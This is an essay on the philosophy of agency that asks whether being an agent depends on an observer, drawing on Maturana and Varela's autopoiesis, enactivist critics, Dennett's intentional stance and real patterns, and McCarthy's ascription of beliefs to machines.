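# Is agency in the eye of the beholder? The observer's part in deciding what counts as an agent

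## What is at issue when agency is called an ascription

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a being that has this capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad use of the word in which nearly everything is an agent, since any two things that affect each other can be said to act on each other. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower, the performance of intentional actions, as when someone turns on a light in order to read. Animals, cells, machines and organisations fall between these two uses, and people disagree about which of them act and which merely move.

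Some biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that nothing is an agent by itself. In their view, agency is an ascription (many writers say "attribution"), meaning a property that an observer credits to a system when describing its movement as action. An observer is whoever, or whatever, picks out a system, watches it and describes it. Opponents of this view hold that some systems are agents because of their own organisation and would be agents even if nobody ever looked. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, frames the choice as whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or a purely ascriptional term.

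### Four cases

Hardly anyone would call a falling stone an agent, since gravity accounts for its whole path, but it is easy to attribute a goal to it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a short philosophical paper written mostly at Google DeepMind, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. They then ask what makes such goals meaningless, a question they do not find easy.

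A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the heating comes on. An engineer built the device for people who like a warm room, so it is unclear whether the goal of keeping the room warm belongs to the thermostat or to those people.

Most discussions of how a bacterium swims towards sugar rely on a simplified account, which Cummins (2014) sets out in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*. The cell has one glucose sensor and two modes of swimming, one directed and one not, and its chance of switching between them depends on how the glucose concentration is changing. Cummins remarks that the mechanism, described this way, looks just like a machine that somebody designed. But the bacterium, unlike a thermostat, lives on what it finds, and biologists still argue over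 what follows from that. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell holds that all living organisms can be causes in their own right, while the philosopher Samir Okasha wants to distinguish the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they act as if they were.

Finally, a person with Parkinson's disease sits with a shaking hand. She is an agent if anyone is, and the energy for the movement comes from her own body. But Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), deny that the tremor is an action, because no goal or norm of hers governs it. Cummins thinks they have picked out the wrong system. He attributes the tremor to a part of the body that has tipped from rest into oscillation, not to the whole body or the person.

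Most people agree that a stone is not an agent and a tremor is not an action, and a theory that implied otherwise would need a strong justification. People disagree about whether a thermostat or a bacterium is an agent.

### Behaviour and action

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, regards their essay as central to the founding of that field. The essay was meant to cover both organisms and machines, so the definition is very wide. Under it, a stone, a thermostat, a bacterium and a hand all behave, and someone can report their behaviour without making any claim about purpose.

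Action is behaviour described as something the system does, for a goal or a reason. Wittgenstein asked what is left over when we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. It seems that something must be left over, because an arm can also go up when nobody raises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm moves because someone tickles him.

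Barandiaran and colleagues compare a person who dives from a cliff into the sea with one who falls off it. For nearly the whole descent, gravity, air friction and wind dominate both bodies in the same way. Statistical measures of what is influencing what would probably miss the difference, which lies in the split second at the edge when the diver's muscles launch the fall. An observer who had filmed only the descent could describe either film as a dive or an accident, and the footage would not show which was right. The same movement can be described both ways because what makes it an action lies outside the movement observed, in what came before, in what was going on inside the body, or in what the person was trying to do. The dispute is over whether the observer finds this further element or supplies it.

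Rosenblueth and colleagues treated purpose as both an interpretation and a fact in one short essay. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admitted that the phrase was vague. A few lines later they wrote that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. When we drink from a glass, they argued, we select the purpose, and our muscles carry it out without our directing each one. They did not count a clock's performance as purposeful, because it runs in an orderly way but towards no particular final condition. They did call a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful. The torpedo, like a thermostat, has negative feedback, which in its case means that its distance from the target corrects its course.

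The essay never settles how feedback, which is a fact about a mechanism, relates to the phrase "may be interpreted", which is about interpreters. Even at the end, the error that drives the feedback is still measured from "the final state interpreted as the purpose".

A philosopher can hold that every action is an action under a description without giving the observer any part in deciding what counts as an action, though the word "description" can suggest otherwise. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work shaped the modern philosophy of action, held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on the light and so alert a burglar. That single event is intentional as turning on the light but unintentional as alerting the burglar. Your aim determines which description fits your intention, whether or not anyone is watching.

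### Three claims that need separating

Someone who says that agency is in the eye of the beholder may mean any of the following:

- (a) We can learn of agency only by observing.
- (b) Whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices the observer makes.
- (c) Being an agent consists in being taken for one.

Claim (a) concerns evidence, and it is probably too strong. Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing "without observation". I can know what I am writing on a board without looking, though I would have to look to know what someone else is writing. The woman with Parkinson's disease can name a cause of her hand's shaking, and she knows without watching the hand that she has no reason for shaking it. The extent of such knowledge is contested. Davidson described a man who presses hard on the page to make ten carbon copies and who may be making all ten intentionally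 without knowing that he is. Still, (a) is safest as a claim about systems other than oneself.

Even with that restriction, (a) does not imply (b). To find out whether a box on the wall is a working thermostat, we have to test it by opening a window or holding a lamp to the sensor, or take off the cover and trace the wiring. Suppose that being an agent simply meant containing a mechanism that corrects departures from a set state. Observation would then be the only way to find out whether the box is an agent, but the answer would not depend on the observer's choices, because the box either contains such a mechanism or does not.

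Claim (b) is worth disputing only if it means that verdicts can still differ after everyone has agreed on what "agent" means. A defender of (b) might reply that adopting this definition was itself a choice, but people have to choose a meaning for every word, so in that sense (b) would be just as true of granite and measles.

Abel and colleagues defend (b) in this stronger form. They borrow most of their definition from Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that nobody can apply it without four further commitments, which together they call a reference frame. The observer must decide where the system ends, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in output count as adapting. Two observers who share the definition can still disagree about whether the thermostat adapts, if one counts any change of output as adaptation and the other sees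 only a fixed rule that gives the same output whenever the temperature is the same. Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

Even if they are right, claim (c) does not follow. If the thermostat jams in mild weather and sends the same signal at every temperature, the household may not notice and may go on crediting it with looking after the room. An engineer whose frame defines adapting as responding to temperature will deny that the jammed thermostat is an agent. Relative to that frame, she is correct and the household is mistaken. But if being an agent consisted in being taken for one, the household's opinion would be enough to make the thermostat an agent.

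A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and neither depends on anyone's opinion. A banknote, by contrast, is money because people accept it as money. Defending (c) requires showing that agency is more like money than like speed. Showing that agency has to be judged relative to a frame is not enough, because the same is true of speed.

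### "Can be viewed as"

The standard textbook definition in artificial intelligence does not fit neatly under any one of these claims. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through actuators. The sensors can be eyes or cameras, and the actuators can be hands or motors. A program can take keystrokes as input and use a screen for output. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's lecture slides based on the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots.

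The definition does not specify who does the viewing or how much ingenuity they may use, so a determined observer could treat the stone's surface as a sensor and its weight as an actuator. This does not trouble Russell and Norvig, who regard the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". In their example, one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after receiving "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Their test is whether the analysis helps, which depends on who is using it and for what purpose, so their view is close to (b).

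The definition does not commit Russell and Norvig to (c). A thing can be viewable as an agent even if nobody ever views it as one, and someone who believes that agency is independent of observers can accept the wording and add that we can view the bacterium this way because it does sense and act. The definition is also neutral on (a). Russell and Norvig note that an experimenter could in principle tabulate an agent's responses from outside by trying every possible sequence of inputs, but a human agent can still know what she is doing without the table.

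Barandiaran and colleagues object that definitions of this type rely on undefined terms, since one must already know what counts as perceiving and acting. Another problem is that Russell and Norvig's definition classifies systems rather than movements. The woman with Parkinson's disease is clearly an agent under this definition, but it doesn't help us tell her tremor from a wave.

Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, still use the definition, which they take to describe the functional role of receiving information and acting on it. Their simplest agent is a quantum circuit that records a binary measurement outcome and sets a two-state device to match. They do not claim that this circuit is equivalent to a human observer. But on their reading the viewer plays almost no part, because whether a circuit fills the role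 does not depend on how anyone views it.

### The main positions

The biologist Humberto Maturana distinguishes the domain of operation, which is what goes on inside a system, from the domain of description, which is what an observer says about the system in its surroundings. He places purpose and action only in the domain of description. For him, the bacterium's aim is therefore part of our account of the bacterium. Cummins quotes the conclusion Maturana drew with Francisco Varela that living systems are "purposeless systems".

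For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the issue is prediction. An observer takes what he calls the intentional stance when she treats a system as rational, attributes beliefs and desires to it, and uses them to predict what it will do. If the predictions succeed, the ascription is appropriate.

Other researchers want to calculate whether a system is an agent, or to what degree, by specifying what the observer knows or which variables she tracks. Abel and colleagues cite one such method, by Zachary Kenton and co-workers, which identifies agents in causal models. Kenton and co-workers state that its results depend on the choice of variables.

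Barandiaran and colleagues hold the opposing view that a system is an agent when its own organisation distinguishes it from its surroundings, makes it a source of activity and gives it norms to meet. They observe that planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, whereas agents can fail to meet their own norms. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, has since restated this position as a claim about a special form of causation, in which actions replace events and norms replace laws.

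Other views replace the single observer with a community. Societies use ascriptions of agency to assign responsibility, and perhaps agency just is a status they grant, as they grant citizenship. This would be a version of (c) in which the community takes something to be an agent.

Theorists of recognition hold that an agent is one of several parties who treat each other as agents and do not merely predict each other. The philosopher Andrea Westlund defends the related thesis that being responsive to others, in a kind of dialogue, is part of what autonomy is and not only one of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes her account as relational.

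## Maturana: purpose and action belong to the observer's description

Humberto Maturana came to his view that purpose belongs to the observer through two problems he met in the 1960s, one in the laboratory and one in the classroom. He was a Chilean neurophysiologist, best known as a co-author of the 1959 paper *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. In his introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), he recalls that he and his fellow frog researchers had assumed there was an objective world that the frog perceives and responds to. He gave up this assumption while studying colour vision in pigeons. Many different mixtures of light look the same to us, and he could not account for colour by mapping the coloured world onto the activity of the nervous system. He got further by relating the activity of the retina to the colours a subject reports. He concluded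 that the nervous system determines its own activity and that the outside world only triggers it.

Meanwhile, his medical students in Santiago kept asking what all living things have had in common since life began. He could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but he couldn't know the list was complete unless he already knew what a living system was. He also decided that the answer could not include purpose or function. A purpose refers to something outside the system, such as a user or a setting, and he wanted to say what a living system is without referring to anything else.

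### What the observer can see

*Biology of Cognition* (Maturana, 1970) starts from the sentence "Anything said is said by an observer." On its own, this is close to a truism. Only observers can describe granite, too, but its hardness doesn't depend on being described.

Maturana's key premise is that an observer sees an organism and its surroundings at the same time and can deal with each separately. A biologist watching a bacterium through a microscope also knows where the sugar is, perhaps because she put it there. The lump of sugar at the far side of the dish affects the bacterium only through the molecules that reach its sensor. So when the biologist reports that the cell is swimming towards the sugar, she is describing a relation between two things that only she can observe together.

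### Machines that produce themselves

Maturana and the biologist Francisco Varela worked out what goes on inside the organism in an essay first published in Chile in 1972, which makes up the second half of the 1980 book. They call living systems machines, meaning that relations among the parts explain them without any vital force. They distinguish a machine's organisation, the relations that make it a certain kind of machine, from its structure, the actual parts and relations of a particular machine. A thermostat with a metal strip and one with a microchip share an organisation but differ in structure.

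Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components. These components interact to keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they mark it off as a concrete unit in space. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions make the membrane that holds them together. A car is also a set of linked processes, but those processes do not produce its parts, which come from a factory. A crystal is not autopoietic either, because its organisation depends on the positions of its parts, not on their continuing production. Maturana and Varela claim that autopoiesis in physical space is both necessary and sufficient for life.

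The theory does not leave every boundary to the observer. Maturana and Varela hold that an autopoietic machine maintains an identity that does not depend on its interactions with an observer, and that its own operation specifies its boundary. With allopoietic machines, which produce something other than themselves, an observer has to say where the machine ends by deciding what counts as its input and output. Abel and colleagues list the system's boundary among the choices every observer must make before judging agency. Maturana and Varela would have agreed about a thermostat, which is allopoietic, but not about a bacterium, whose own operation specifies its boundary.

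### Triggering a change and specifying it

Maturana's next premise, in *Biology of Language* (1978), is that the structure of any system, living or not, determines every change it can undergo. Something outside the system may trigger a change, but it does not determine what the change will be. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote his example of a machine that washes or plays music when somebody presses a button. Pressing the button starts the machine, but the machine's structure determines what it then does. Similarly, a cold draught switches on the heating if the thermostat works and does nothing if the thermostat has jammed. The draught is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the thermostat's structure.

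Maturana supports this premise by asking what would happen if it were false. If an outside thing could dictate a system's state, which he calls an instructive interaction, all systems open to such instruction would take up the same state under the same influence, and nobody could tell them apart. Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, compares a scientist studying such systems to King Midas, because the scientist's instruments would turn whatever they touched into something else. In *Metadesign*, he remarks that even the Catholic Church recognises the principle, because it counts a violation of it as a miracle.

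The argument excludes influences that would dictate a system's state whatever the system was like, but it allows ordinary cases in which the system and the influence both contribute. A jukebox's wiring fixes which record goes with each button, and the customer's choice of button determines which record plays. Maturana can accept this, since the wiring is part of the jukebox's structure, but it means that what he calls a trigger can make a very specific difference to what a system does.

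Maturana uses structural coupling to explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings so well even though the surroundings never instruct them. The surroundings trigger some of the changes that an organism's structure allows and not others, and each change alters what can affect the organism next. An organism that goes through this process without disintegrating ends up with a structure that matches the world it lives in. In his example of bone, the body lays down thin plates without regard to the direction of stress and constantly replaces them. Because it tends to reabsorb the plates that are not under stress, those that remain come to lie along the lines of stress. An observer who saw only the finished bone might well say that the body had arranged the plates in order to bear the load.

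### The pilot and the submarine navigator

For Maturana, behaviour is what an observer sees when she relates the changes in an organism to an environment. Behaviour therefore belongs to the domain of description, while the interactions of the organism's parts belong to the domain of operation. He denies that anyone could deduce behaviour from physiology alone, before observing how the two go together, though he does not deny that physiology generates behaviour.

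He illustrates this in both of his 1978 papers with a pilot who lands in thick fog by instruments. When the pilot climbs out, his wife and friends congratulate him on a wonderful landing. He is puzzled and says he did not fly or land, but only kept certain dials within specified readings. Maturana thinks an organism's nervous system is in the same position. When an observer sees courtship, inside the animal there are only patterns of nervous activity leading to other patterns.

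*The Tree of Knowledge*, another book with Varela, replaces the pilot with the navigator of a submarine. People on the shore see the submarine skilfully avoiding reefs, but the navigator inside has only been moving levers. Suppose we put the same submarine in an empty tank and fed its instruments the readings they had given at sea. The navigator would move the same levers in the same order, but there would be no reefs to avoid. "Avoiding reefs" therefore describes only the voyage at sea, although nothing inside the submarine differs between the two. Similarly, a thermostat switches the heating off in the same way whether the room is warm or someone is holding a lamp to the sensor.

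This shows that a description in terms of reefs depends on more than what happens inside. It does not show that the navigator lacks purposes, since by his own account he wants to keep the instruments in order. In Anscombe's terms, his action is intentional under the description "moving the levers" but not under "avoiding the reefs".

Maturana's story persuades us because we know what it is for a person to do one thing knowingly and another unknowingly. He could retell it about the navigator's brain, where no neuron is trying to move a lever, but neurons do nothing knowingly, so that contrast would not apply. He would need a separate argument that the navigator has no purposes either.

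### "Purposeless systems"

The separate argument is in a chapter of *Autopoiesis and Cognition* called "Dispensability of Teleonomy". Teleonomy is the apparent purposefulness of living things, and biologists use the word to avoid implying any vital force. Jacques Monod had made it central to his account of life. Maturana and Varela reply that an observer always places a machine in some context, in practice or in thought, and follows how its outputs vary with its inputs there. What we call the machine's aim is the connection the observer draws between these variations and the context. Similarly, they argue that a part has a function only with reference to some larger whole whose state counts as the goal. However direct the causal links are, the suggestion of design comes from the observer. They conclude that "living systems, as physical autopoietic machines, are purposeless systems."

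Maturana and Varela do not object to talk of purpose as a way of communicating. If you tell someone that a device keeps a room warm, she can work out much of the thermostat's design for herself, which saves a long explanation. But the two also say that an observer can ascribe a purpose to any machine or process that follows a predictable course, if she chooses a suitable context. This would include Abel and colleagues' rock, with its goal of rolling downhill. Maturana and Varela take this as a sign that ascribing a purpose reveals nothing about how a system is organised. That inference is too quick. If purposes can be ascribed to anything, the mere possibility of ascribing one proves nothing, but some ascriptions may still be better grounded than others.

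The word "purposeless" also fits badly with claim (c), that being an agent consists in being taken for one. Biologists often describe cells as purposeful. If that were enough to make them so, cells would have purposes, which Maturana and Varela deny. Elsewhere in the chapter they allow a machine an aim of a sort, which lies in the domain of the observer who sets the context, and this is closer to claim (b). So one can read them as saying that living things have no purposes, or that living things have purposes only relative to a context somebody has chosen. The two readings differ on whether a biologist who says that a bacterium is looking for food has made a mistake.

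### When every behaviour is an action

Maturana does not define agency in these texts. He usually uses the word "agent" for anything outside a system that triggers a change in it, so a draught would count. He comes closest to discussing agency in *Cognition*, where he writes that from the observer's point of view "every behavior is action in some domain". He explains that writing, eating and philosophical conversation are very different actions to someone watching, but in the nervous system they are all changing relations of activity among neurons.

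Maturana thinks we say that an animal or a person knows something when we see "effective action" in a domain we have in mind. A dog takes a slipper to play with, and its owner says that it does not know what slippers are for. A teacher asks a student to find the height of a tower with an altimeter, and the student uses the altimeter's length to triangulate the tower, so the teacher fails him for not knowing physics. Maturana considers both performances flawless in themselves. The dog dealt properly with a toy and the student with a geometry problem, and each made a mistake only in a domain that someone else had chosen.

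The student is a persuasive case because his answer is right, but the woman with Parkinson's disease shows a problem with the general principle. On this principle, her tremor is behaviour and therefore also action in some domain, and an observer can distinguish it from a wave of the hand only by choosing a domain in which they differ. Yet the woman knows the difference without consulting an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues can say that a wave serves a goal of hers and the tremor does not, whereas Maturana can say only that the two movements come from different patterns of nervous activity and that people describe them differently.

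The explicit claim about agency comes from a reader of Maturana. In *The Biological Roots of Cognition and the Social Origins of Mind*, Villalobos (2014) lists agency with information, control and teleology, and calls them all "descriptive projections introduced by the observer". This is a reasonable extension of what Maturana says about purpose, if agency requires purpose.

Maturana's earliest text on the subject lends some support to the opposite view. In 1970 he called a system cognitive if its organisation defines a domain in which "it can act with relevance to the maintenance of itself", and he counted every living system as cognitive. He also wrote that the function of the living organisation is to produce and maintain that organisation. An opponent who thinks cells are agents could accept both statements. Maturana later explained that he had seen the need to reject notions of purpose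 and function before he knew how to do without them, which may be why the 1970 text still uses them.

### Varela changes his mind

Varela, who had co-authored the sentence about purposeless systems, soon gave purpose a larger role. *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account* (Cummins, 2020) discusses a book that Varela published alone in 1979, in which he treats purpose as shorthand. An observer who describes a system by its purpose skips the intermediate steps of a long causal chain and keeps the patterns that interest her community. Cummins stresses that nobody could write out the full chain. One might in principle list every reaction in a cell, but not the whole history that produced that cell and fitted it to its surroundings.

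Cummins uses the heart to show how the shorthand works. Described by its operation, a heart is a mass of several types of cell that contracts rhythmically. When we consider it as part of a body whose survival we care about, we describe it as a pump. In another context, the pulsation might be an incidental detail.

On Varela's 1979 account, observers decide which causal patterns are worth a short name, but the patterns must already exist. A shorthand can therefore be wrong, as "the heart digests food" would be, whereas "the heart pumps blood" describes something that happens. This makes the account less dismissive of purpose than the 1972 essay, in which Varela and Maturana said that purpose and function do nothing to explain how a system works.

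By the 1990s Varela was placing significance in the organism itself. Varela (1997) argues that when a living thing produces its own identity, it also produces a point of reference for its interactions. This gives it a perspective, which he calls the source of intentional and semantic values for all organisms, and he concludes that living systems "bring forth significance". In *Life after Kant* (2002), he and Andreas Weber wrote of natural purposes.

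The philosopher Evan Thompson, who developed this approach under the name of enactivism, applies it to the swimming bacterium in a passage that Villalobos and Ward quote. Thompson says that sucrose is a real part of the chemical surroundings, but is food only in relation to the bacterium's metabolism. Maturana would agree that "food" names a relation, but he would say that an observer draws it. Thompson and the later Varela hold that the bacterium's own way of living brings it about.

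### Villalobos and Ward's defence of Maturana

Villalobos and Ward think that Varela's successors have not justified this conclusion. They point out that nobody says a river moves according to its own purposes or that lightning chooses its path to the ground, and ask what entitles us to talk differently about organisms. Enactivists, who are strongly influenced by the philosopher Hans Jonas, answer that organisms have a circular organisation. For example, a bacterium's movements affect what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves. Maturana accepted this circularity too, and Villalobos and Ward argue that it does not support talk of purpose.

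They say that you can tell where a drawn arrow begins, where it ends and where it points, but that these questions have no good answer for a circle. The loop of sensing and moving runs from the organism through the environment and back, and each part of it is a link like the others. We think of the organism as directed at the environment because we watch it from the environment. They compare this to saying that a moving object is approaching, which depends on the point of reference as well as the object.

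Enactivists can reply that a bacterium responds to some features of its surroundings and ignores others, and that this selectivity gives it a direction. Villalobos and Ward answer with the example of a candle flame, which needs certain gases, such as oxygen, to keep burning and isn't sustained by others, such as argon and carbon dioxide. The flame is selective too, but nobody concludes that it seeks out or values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward concede that selectivity and circular organisation might together amount to purpose even though neither does alone. But they think enactivists need to explain why the combination should matter.

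It is fair to demand the missing step, but the circle proves less than they suggest. The thermostat, boiler and room also form a loop. When someone opens a window, the boiler works much harder and the room's temperature hardly changes. The loop keeps the temperature steady by varying the boiler's output, and anyone who measures both will find this. A circle of causes can therefore favour a particular state, and this is a fact about the mechanism. Rosenblueth and colleagues had built their account of purpose on this kind of feedback. Villalobos could answer, as he argues in his thesis, that stability only makes a system look purposeful. But then the dispute is about whether purpose is anything more than the right kind of stability, and comparing circles with arrows does not settle that.

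Their circle of sensing and moving is also not the only one available. It has no natural boundary between inside and outside, but the circle of production in a cell does, as Maturana and Varela themselves insisted. Having a boundary is not the same as having a goal, so enactivists still have to explain goals, but they can start from a difference between the cell and the candle flame that does not depend on the observer's point of view.

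Villalobos and Ward allow that Maturana's theory may be misguided and that enactivists may yet find other grounds for their descriptions of organisms.

### Does determinism leave room for purpose?

Structural determinism seems to be Maturana's strongest premise against purpose. If a bacterium's structure fixes everything it does, a purpose seems to play no part in causing its behaviour. Similarly, the heating comes on because the thermostat's metal strip cools, bends and closes a circuit. That causal account is complete without adding that the thermostat is for keeping the room warm. To that extent Maturana is right, because a purpose is not another cause alongside the workings of the parts. It is neither a special force nor a future state that acts backwards in time to bring itself about.

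But few of his present opponents think of purpose in that way. Someone may hold that to have a purpose is to have a certain kind of organisation, such as one that corrects departures from a set state or keeps itself in existence. She will agree that the system's structure determines every change in it, and add that this is how the purpose gets carried out. A thermostat's wiring determines what it does, and the thermostat still regulates temperature. Maturana also holds that structural determinism is true of every system. If it ruled out purposes, it would rule them out for the engineer as well as for the thermostat, and then it is hard to see where the purposes that people give to their machines could come from.

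Maturana's treatment of regulation suggests the same reply. In *Cognition* he says that regulation and homeostasis (keeping a variable within limits) take place only in a "metadomain", because the whole plays no part in the processes among its components. Yet he and Varela define autopoietic machines as homeostatic, and they plainly mean that this is true of the machines. If a cell can be homeostatic even though homeostasis doesn't move its molecules, we can't conclude that it has no purpose just because purpose doesn't move them either.

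Maturana and Varela's other reason is that purpose refers to a context wider than the system. But many relations do, and most of them hold without an observer. Sugar keeps a bacterium alive in a pond that nobody has looked at. Describing this requires an observer, but so does describing granite. To show that purpose is different, one would have to show that the relevant context exists only because an observer has chosen it. This is plausible for the thermostat, which can serve as a heating control or a paperweight, but less plausible for a cell, which falls apart without food whatever context anyone has in mind.

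Maturana calls structural determinism "an epistemological necessity", something a scientist must assert to build explanatory models. As a rule about what explanations may contain, it can justify leaving purposes out of them, but it cannot establish that there are no purposes.

Maturana's later work makes his 1972 conclusion even harder to maintain. In *Reality*, Maturana (1988) argues that observers, being living systems, cannot tell perception from illusion at the moment of experience. A trout that leaps at an angler's feathered hook learns that the fly was an illusion only after it is caught, and he thinks we are in the same position. He infers that no observer can make claims about things as they are independently of what observers do. In his view, different ways of drawing distinctions bring forth different domains of reality, all equally legitimate though not equally desirable. By that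 standard, a biologist who describes a bacterium as a purposeless machine and one who describes it as looking for food may both be speaking legitimately, each within her own domain. Maturana could still recommend the first description to anyone who wants to know how the cell works, but he could no longer claim that it describes the cell as it is independently of any observer.

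## Dennett: an agent is what can be predicted by treating it as rational

Maturana and Varela allowed people to talk of purposes because it shortens explanations. Dennett also started from the usefulness of such talk, but he came to a nearly opposite conclusion. He thinks that if treating a system as though it had beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it will do, then it has them, because having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes this claim about believers and does not define agency. But the strategy it describes is to treat a system as a rational agent, and later writers have read it as a theory of agency too.

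### The three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of, what is acting on it, and the laws of nature. A cook does roughly this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, that assumption fails and we have to return to the physical stance.

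The intentional stance is named for a technical sense of "intentional", which describes states that are about something, as a belief that there is milk in the fridge is about the milk. You first decide to treat the system as a rational agent. You then work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what desires it ought to have. From these you predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

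Dennett credits a system with believing every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. He also credits people with basic desires, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. You start by assuming perfect rationality and lower the estimate when you have to. Suppose a woman about to leave the house hears rain. She believes it is raining, and she presumably wants to stay dry. She hung her umbrella by the door last night, so she knows where it is. You can predict that she will take it without knowing anything about her brain.

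We can also find beliefs and desires that fit what a stone or a lectern does, but they don't help us predict it. Dennett credits the lectern in his lecture room with believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everyone already knew it would and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Abel and colleagues' rock, which has the goal of rolling downhill, raises the same problem. If the rock lodges behind a tree, an observer who took the goal seriously would expect it to find a way round, but it will stay where it is.

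Lightning is a harder case. Villalobos and Ward thought that nobody says lightning chooses its path to the ground, but Dennett's electrician said something close to that. He explained that lightning always wants the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and thinking of it this way helped him work out how to protect Dennett's water pump. Dennett admits that some such descriptions are metaphors or outright frauds, but he still thinks that separating the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat that way would be an endless task.

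Dennett is willing, for the sake of argument, to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs, though even these can hardly be about heat, since the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. The more he adds, the fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and the more definitely its states are about the temperature of the room. He finds no point in this series of improvements at which real beliefs begin.

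The intentional stance becomes hard to do without when we want to predict a chess program's moves. Few players could predict its next move from its circuits, or even from its code. But anyone who knows chess can predict that it won't take a knight if it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. The stance seldom identifies the exact move the program will make, but Dennett estimates that it usually eliminates about ninety per cent of the legal moves.

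### McCarthy's parallel proposal

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, reached a similar position about machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand or repair the machine. He argues that ascribing beliefs can help even someone who has a program's complete listing and could in principle simulate everything it does, because she usually can't observe the program's present state directly and the simulation might be a billion times too slow. A programmer can also often find a fault by first diagnosing it as a false belief, then looking for where the code stores that belief.

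McCarthy also proposes that a machine's output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. He thinks that such a statement is true or false only within a simplified theory that lets us change the intentions and hold everything else fixed. He gives the example of two ski instructors who disagree about how a skier could have avoided a fall. One says that the skier should have bent his knees, and the other says that he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film, they can agree that the first was right because they share a theory of skiing. Deliberate action may seem to vanish if we examine a machine only in terms of its total physical state. McCarthy therefore makes deliberate action relative to a theory but not to anyone's opinion, since the second instructor was wrong.

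### When a pattern is real

Dennett denies that a system could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed if we took it is, he says, "perfectly objective". Astrologers also have a strategy for predicting people, and their enthusiasm for it doesn't make it work. An engineer who understands thermostats doesn't need to credit them with beliefs, but that understanding doesn't change whether the stance would succeed.

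In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say what sort of objective fact this is. He prints a grid of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so the grid looks like a row of five black squares. Sending this picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, and sending the rule that produces it takes far fewer. If nine of the dots are the wrong colour, the sender can add a list of exceptions to the rule. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so the list takes about ninety bits, and the total is still far below 900. As the errors multiply, the saving shrinks, until the exceptions take as many bits as the picture and there is no pattern left.

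Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A real pattern can therefore go unnoticed or contain mistakes. The criterion also explains why people put up with the mistakes, because a simple rule that is wrong a quarter of the time can be a better choice than a complicated one that is nearly always right, if the complicated one takes too long to work out.

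Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It has no players and consists of a grid of square cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies it patiently can predict the future of any arrangement without error.

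Players describe some arrangements as objects rather than as separate cells. A glider is a five-cell shape that reappears four ticks later, one square further along the diagonal. Another shape, an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and repair itself. Someone who thinks in gliders and eaters can predict a good deal without computing each cell, but her predictions hold only if no stray debris gets in the way. Mathematicians have proved that such parts could form a general-purpose computer. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across at one millimetre per cell.

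Such a computer could run a chess program. An observer who looked at the screen without knowing this would see flickering dots. If she worked out which streams of gliders stand for which moves, she could predict the next stream by asking what a good player would do, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

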